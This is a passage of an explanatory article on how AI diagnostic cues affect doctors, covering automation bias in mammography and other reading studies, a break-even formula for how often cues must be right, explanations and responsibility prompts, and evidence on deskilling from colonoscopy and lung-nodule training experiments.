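Surprisingly, the program's false alarms did no harm. Among the healthy women whose mammograms it had marked, readers correctly cleared 21% when reading without AI and 39% when they could see the marks. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did so with AI. The program had marked three areas on it, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. The low scores may have reassured the readers.

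Another possible explanation is that readers became more reluctant to call women back in the second round, when they had the AI. That would make them miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, and Taib's results show both changes. The program could have caused this reluctance, but so could having seen the cases before, since every reader worked without AI first. Giving half the readers the AI first would have helped to separate the two causes.

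In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), three radiologists used the AI first when reading chest X-rays. When the AI marked the abnormality, all three were more accurate than they were without it. When it missed one, two still did slightly better with AI than without it, but the accuracy of the third, who had accepted 99% of the correct marks, fell from 66.7% to 16.7%. The percentages imply that the AI missed only 12 cases, but the results suggest that an average can hide one reader who depends heavily on the marks when others don't.

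### How often a cue has to be right

Since cues can both help and harm, their overall effect depends on how often they are right. Suppose right cues raise accuracy by a certain gain, and wrong or missing ones lower it by a certain loss. On average, accuracy changes by:

change = share right × gain − share wrong × loss

The change is positive only if:

share right > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

The share of cancers a program must mark to break even has the same form as Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold, with the loss from a bad cue in place of the harm of needless treatment. If the loss is 32 points, as in Taib's study, and we assume a gain of 8 points, the break-even share is 32 ÷ 40, or 80%. A program that marked 90% of cancers would raise the readers' sensitivity by 4 points, and one that marked 70% would lower it by 4.

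In Taib's test set, the program marked 65% of the cancers, well below this break-even point. Programs in ordinary screening should do better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening with AI found a larger share of cancers than screening without it, which suggests the gains outweighed the losses there.

The size of the gain matters as much as the size of the loss. If the gain were only 2 points, the program would have to mark 94% of cancers to offset the loss. Small gains are plausible for experienced readers. Hall (2025) describes a study in which AI improved an overall measure of 12 radiologists' accuracy by 4% but made no difference to their sensitivity.

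The other experiments with an unaided comparison give different break-even points:

| Source of the figures | Gain | Loss | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taib's mammogram readers, with an assumed gain | 8 | 32 | 80% |
| The chest X-ray reader who accepted most marks | 17 | 50 | 75% |
| Jabbour's hospital clinicians | 4.4 | 11.3 | 72% |
| Cusacovich's family doctors | 18 | 18 | 50% |

The last row is calculated from the published counts of correct first diagnoses. A wrong suggestion seems to have lowered accuracy from about 30% to 12%, roughly as much as a right one raised it. The program was right in about 62% of consultations, so it should have helped on balance, and the doctors' first diagnoses were somewhat more accurate with it. Jabbour's figures fit the formula less well because a standard model is not always right. None of these percentages is precise enough to use as a purchasing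 standard.

The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. A wrong suggestion of embolism may lead to an unnecessary scan for the woman, while a wrong suggestion of pneumonia could leave a clot untreated. A hospital should therefore give more weight to missed clots, and demand more accuracy from a program that could cause them to be missed.

Making doctors more suspicious of every cue would not lower the break-even share. If a warning halved the program's influence on Taib's readers, whether the program was right or wrong, the loss would fall from 32 to 16 and the gain from 8 to 4, so the break-even share would still be 80%. A useful remedy has to help doctors reject bad cues without making them reject as many good ones.

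### What the models of reasoning predict

A wrong cue could act as a false first pattern. The doctor sees "pneumonia", remembers typical pneumonia and finds that the woman resembles it. The cue should then do the most harm when it comes before the doctor's own impression, and doctors who already recognise the disease should resist it. The AI's flags influenced Fogliato's veterinary radiologists more when they saw the flags from the start, which fits the first prediction. The effect of experience in the mammogram and brain-scan experiments fits the second. But experience does not always protect doctors from a false pattern, since Hatala's misleading patient descriptions affected residents and not students.

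Under the hypothetico-deductive model, a different danger is that the doctor may test the program's hypothesis in a biased way. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians decided how much of an effective drug to give to patients whom an AI system had classified by how sensitive they were to it. Most gave more doses to patients wrongly classified as highly sensitive, then judged the drug more effective in those patients. Their own decisions had probably produced some of the apparent evidence, because more doses of an effective drug give the doctor more chances to see it work. The physicians' attitudes to AI made no detectable difference.

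The same could happen with the woman. If the doctor gives antibiotics because the program showed "infection", and her fever then falls on its own, the doctor may take her improvement as proof of infection.

A cue could also give a doctor a reason to stop searching, as in premature closure. This is the most natural explanation of how a missing cue affects a doctor, since it names no disease to recognise or test. In aviation research quoted in *Black Box Warning*, Skitka and colleagues argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. Taib's eye-tracking research seems consistent with this. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib as attributing the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses".

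However, the change in gaze was very small. On the cancers that the program had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second with AI and 0.47 without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. That seems too small to explain why they missed nearly half of the cancers they had previously found. Some readers probably looked at the right place and took the missing mark as evidence that it was harmless, much as Staal's residents misjudged evidence they had seen. If so, a missing cue biases how doctors interpret a finding as well as shortening their search for one.

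### Explanations, warnings and training

An explanation should let a doctor see when the program has relied on the wrong evidence, but in Jabbour's experiment explanations failed to reduce the harm from biased predictions. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that designers still had much to do to make explanations that clinicians can understand. Sánchez points out that many explanations are approximations calculated separately, after the prediction, so they may persuade the doctor without showing how the program reached its answer.

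Explanations also add little on average. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but that further gain could easily have been chance.

Human-AI Coevolution, an online list of research, summarises an experiment in which explanations worked much better. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made discordant. Without explanations, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of the discordant cases and anchoring in 33.9%. Adding similar maps as explanations roughly halved both. A study this small, at one centre, does not outweigh Jabbour's result from 457 clinicians, but it is a reason to keep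 testing explanations that a reader can check against the image. These maps cannot help with a cancer that the program has not marked.

A system could also show its uncertainty by displaying a probability with each output, as Dratsch suggested to RSNA, the North American radiology society. The example from Taib's study, where readers cleared a healthy woman with low suspicion scores, is consistent with this. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (2026), 175 students played clinicians who had to detect an invented disease in coloured tissue samples. Warning them about the AI's errors made them adopt less of its bias. Doctors reading real scans can use much more information than colour, and they may stop noticing a warning that appears with every patient.

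Having doctors answer before they see the AI's output would protect better against missing cues than against wrong ones. A radiologist who marks suspicious areas first has already recorded the cancers they would have found alone, and can lose them only by deleting the marks. Doctors who then see a wrong suggestion may still move their answer towards it, as the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did.

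The evidence on training is limited. The physicians in Qazi's trial made more errors when given flawed advice despite their 20-hour course, so such a course does not fully protect doctors. But every physician in the trial had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. To measure the benefit of training, a trial would have to give flawed advice to both trained and untrained doctors.

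### Making the doctor responsible

Hospitals and regulators often rely on a human to catch AI errors. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that this assumes people review AI output effectively and consistently, which "does not always hold true". Dratsch suggested that doctors might review it better if they felt accountable for the decision.

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this idea with 96 physicians in China. Each physician diagnosed ten vignettes, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from ChatGPT and could revise their answer if the two differed. The researchers randomly varied what they told physicians about who was responsible for the result.

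| What the physicians learned about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.2% |
| The physician was fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally | 49.6% |
| Reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed | 71.7% |

Full responsibility had no detectable effect on accuracy. Sharing responsibility may have made diagnoses less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians who shared it were also significantly worse at judging their own accuracy. Only the reminders at moments of disagreement clearly improved accuracy.

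Liu and Wu did not separate cases in which ChatGPT was right from those in which it was wrong. Physicians who received the reminders agreed with ChatGPT more often and revised more of their diagnoses than those who had learned nothing about responsibility. They may have scored higher by accepting more good advice rather than by rejecting more bad advice. The experiment therefore supports prompting doctors when they disagree with a program, but it does not show that the prompts reduce automation bias. Such prompts also cannot appear when the doctor and the program make the same mistake.

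The physicians in the experiment faced no real legal risk. Sánchez explains that in practice, a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims citing AI as a possible factor. Sánchez suspects that uncertainty about liability will lead doctors to order extra tests to protect themselves, but no study has examined this.

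A law that requires human oversight may change little if a doctor can satisfy it by signing the program's recommendation. Sánchez endorses the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol's advice that doctors should record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and that the reason should be something other than that the program made it. The emergency doctor treating the woman with chest pain would have to write down why infection explained her symptoms better than a clot, and might notice that infection did not explain her sore calf.

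## What regular AI cues do to a doctor's own skill

A doctor who has to write down why infection explains the woman's symptoms better than a clot needs to know what a clot looks like. Some researchers fear that doctors who see AI-generated cues every day will gradually lose such knowledge, or never gain it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Doctors learn to recognise a disease by judging many cases and finding out whether they were right.
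2. When a cue arrives first, the doctor accepts or checks the program's judgement instead of making one.
3. Doctors who regularly work this way therefore store fewer patterns, and the ones they have may fade.
4. Doctors need those patterns to notice a wrong cue, so they catch fewer of the program's errors.

*Ontological deskilling* summarises the concern as a loss of opportunities for "repetition, correction, and consolidation".

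The last step has the best support, since experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners did in the mammogram and brain-scan experiments. The first step is only partly right. Students in the electrocardiogram experiments learned partly from tracings whose diagnosis the experimenter had given them, so people can learn a pattern without judging the case first. The second step is the most doubtful, because a doctor who reads "pulmonary embolism" on a screen may still study the evidence and reach a judgement.

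### Losing a skill, never acquiring it and learning it wrongly

*Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of harm. Deskilling is the loss of a skill the doctor once had. An emergency doctor who used to ask every breathless patient about their legs might stop because the program usually prompts the question. Never-skilling is the failure to develop a skill, as when a trainee who has always had the prompt never learns to think of the question. Mis-skilling is learning something wrong from the program. If the program treats a painless calf as strong evidence against a clot, the trainee may do the same for years.

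Never-skilling may involve more than missing knowledge. In JMIR, a digital medicine journal, Liu and colleagues suggest that trainees may also fail to learn when to trust a program's output and may become worse at noticing their own uncertainty.

*Deskilling dilemma* predicts both that disrupted early training will keep doctors from developing pattern recognition and that pattern recognition will crowd out their ability to form hypotheses from ambiguous findings. Both could happen, but to different doctors or at different career stages, so a study of one group cannot show what happens to all doctors.

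### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced a program that marks possible polyps on the screen, then used it on some dates but not others.

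The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the AI program was introduced, 1,443 in total. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of them before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

But the centres' workload also changed, and the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never received the program. In January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Science Media Centre (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who suggested that a heavier workload might have left doctors with less time or more fatigue.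 Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the endoscopists spent examining each bowel, which might have tested this.

Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. However, the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

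In the second period, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, which is also lower than the 28.4% from before AI was introduced, though chance could explain this difference. Fatigue or a different mix of patients would lower detection both with and without AI. A loss of skill could also lower both rates if AI made up for only part of the loss.

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists probably still knew what an adenoma looks like. They averaged almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, but had been exposed to AI for only about three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on such programs become less motivated and less focused when working without them. A lapse in attention would still harm patients, but a doctor could presumably correct it much faster than a loss of knowledge.

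### Newer studies from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

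| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences in who did the colonoscopies, the inexperienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were almost the same as before AI. Without that adjustment, they appear to have kept more than half of their improvement, but the three with the lowest detection rates at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. The program had helped these endoscopists while it was on, without making them better or worse afterwards.

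Among the experienced endoscopists, the odds were 7% lower after AI than before it, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The 31% reduction in the Polish study lies outside that interval. But Pedersen and colleagues did not count polyps under 5 millimetres. The Polish endoscopists may have been missing mainly small growths, since the number of advanced adenomas they found per colonoscopy hardly changed. If so, the measure Pedersen and colleagues used could have missed a similar loss.

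Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. The study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who started with high detection rates continued to improve in the rooms without AI, while the others showed no significant change. The researchers matched similar patients but did not randomise them, and they excluded colonoscopies by novices.

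These two studies make a large, lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists unlikely, but they can't rule out a small or temporary one. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work for periods with and without AI, in random order.

### Two experiments on learning to diagnose lung cancer

Studies of experienced endoscopists can show whether doctors lose a skill, but not whether beginners acquire one. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, tested skill acquisition with 576 medical novices at a Chinese teaching hospital. The participants attended a one-hour lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases, then judged whether the nodules in 30 chest CT scans were benign or malignant. An AI system could outline the nodule, list its features and estimate the probability of cancer. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

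In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 336 participants to have AI in the workshop, while judging the scans, both or neither.

| AI in the workshop | AI while judging the scans | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

The first two rows show participants' accuracy without AI help. Training with AI improved it by 3.2 percentage points, or about one more correct answer per 30 scans. The confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 6.3 points, so the benefit may be very small.

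The second experiment, with another 240 participants, found a larger effect. One group had AI for the first 15 scans only. On the last 15, they were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.8% for those who had never had AI. A third group scored 82.4% after using a simpler version of the AI in the workshop only. This version showed the nodule and the probability of cancer but not the list of features.

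These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that a cue replaces the learner's judgement. Participants saw the AI's estimate alongside the scan and did not have to give their own answer first, yet they still seem to have judged for themselves. While they had AI, participants in the second experiment disagreed with it 76% of the time when it was wrong and 14% of the time when it was right.

Learning with AI did not make participants worse at noticing its errors, either. In the first experiment, those who had AI while judging the scans rejected about two thirds of its wrong answers, whether or not they had also trained with it. He and colleagues also report that training with AI made participants better at rejecting wrong advice. That finding depends on counting the AI as calling a nodule benign unless it puts the chance of cancer at 95% or more. Under this rule, a participant who saw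 an estimate of 80% and diagnosed cancer would count as having overruled the AI.

However, participants who trained with AI tended to make the same mistakes. The researchers simulated groups of three who decided by majority vote. Shared mistakes made these groups less accurate than groups whose members erred independently, by 6.4 percentage points after training with AI and 5.1 points after training without it. A second opinion may therefore be less useful if it comes from a colleague who learned from the same program. Using AI for the first half of the scans had the opposite effect, reducing this loss of accuracy from 5.2 points to 2.6.

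The experiments covered only a brief period of learning and a single yes-or-no decision. The comparison group is also a serious limitation. He and colleagues describe no step in which participants learned the true diagnoses of the 30 scans, so those without AI were practising without any answers. Residents in a hospital usually have a supervisor who corrects them. They may learn more with AI than with no feedback, but still less than they would from a good supervisor.

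### From images to histories

In colonoscopy and CT reading, the doctor can still see the evidence when the AI is off, so an endoscopist who has become less attentive may still notice a large polyp. In diagnosis by history and testing, a doctor has no similar reminder to ask about the calf.

A language model can also give a complete answer that the user can accept without studying the case. He and colleagues think this may be why their results differ from those of some studies outside medicine. In one, students who had received complete solutions to mathematics problems from GPT did worse when they lost access to it. In another, programmers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar set of tools later understood the tools less well, especially if they had let the AI write the code. These tasks resemble forming and testing hypotheses more than polyp detection does, so the two studies give more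 reason for concern than the Polish study. But the tasks still differ from diagnosis, and most practising doctors already know how to diagnose, while the students and programmers were still learning.

Some writers extend the Polish result too confidently. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls it the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can reduce unaided performance, and suggests that psychologists' diagnostic skills might suffer similarly. It also describes the fall as a 6% decline in diagnostic accuracy, but the study measured how often endoscopists found an adenoma, not how often they were right.

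Direct evidence about history-taking is scarce. Sánchez looked for studies of doctors' unaided performance after exposure to AI, but only the Polish study, out of the review's nine main studies, tested this. The Kenyan study of red alerts did not test clinicians after switching the alerts off. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses two studies of medical students, but one used self-reported outcomes. Students who feel they reason better with AI may be wrong about how they would do alone.

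### When a cue works as feedback

AI cues could instead improve a doctor's skill by providing feedback that ordinary practice can lack. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home with antibiotics may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. If a program suggests embolism and the doctor later sees the scan, the doctor can check the suggestion against the result. A program could also show a trainee several embolisms that look like pneumonia in one afternoon, while the trainee might wait years to see them on a ward. Andrade (2025), in *Medicine Beyond Machines*, sees this potential for practice cases and feedback, but warns that overuse could stunt trainees' diagnostic intuition and recommends mandatory sessions without AI.

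Colonoscopy suits this kind of learning because an endoscopist can look at a marked area at once, and a laboratory can later identify any tissue removed. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the AI-trained group found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The AI-trained group also seems to have spent about a minute longer examining the bowel, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully from the program's frequent alerts.

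This result is less certain than its 6,000 patients suggest, because the study in effect compares two groups of three doctors, whom the researchers did not assign at random. Orzeszko and colleagues cite adenoma detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees, so one or two naturally good endoscopists could have produced the whole difference.

In *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) examined whether 30 endoscopists became better over time at identifying polyp types by sight. The odds of a correct answer rose by 3.4% a month with AI and by 1.1% a month without it, though the smaller rise could have been chance. The researchers say this supports the idea that AI improves skill, but if the doctors had become more skilled, they should also have improved when working without it. They may instead have become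 better at using the program.

A program seems most likely to weaken a doctor's skill if it gives a finished answer that the doctor can accept without looking at the evidence, and if the doctor never has to work without it. The best evidence comes from the studies outside medicine, where people given hints or partial answers lost less skill than those given complete solutions. The lung cancer experiments suggest that people can learn even from a complete answer if they examine the evidence beside it and have a reason to try. They do not show whether people would learn more by answering before they see the AI's answer, or how much they would gain from also being told the true diagnosis.

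A trial could test both by randomly assigning residents to see the program's suggestions before or after giving their own, and telling half of each group how their patients' cases turned out. Some months later, all the residents would question simulated patients without using AI. A final set of cases with wrong suggestions would show whether they could still recognise the program's errors.

Some useful feedback doesn't require a program that diagnoses. If the emergency doctor had gone off shift before the woman's scan, the hospital's record system could send the doctor the result. The doctor would then remember her as a patient with a clot rather than as another case of pneumonia.
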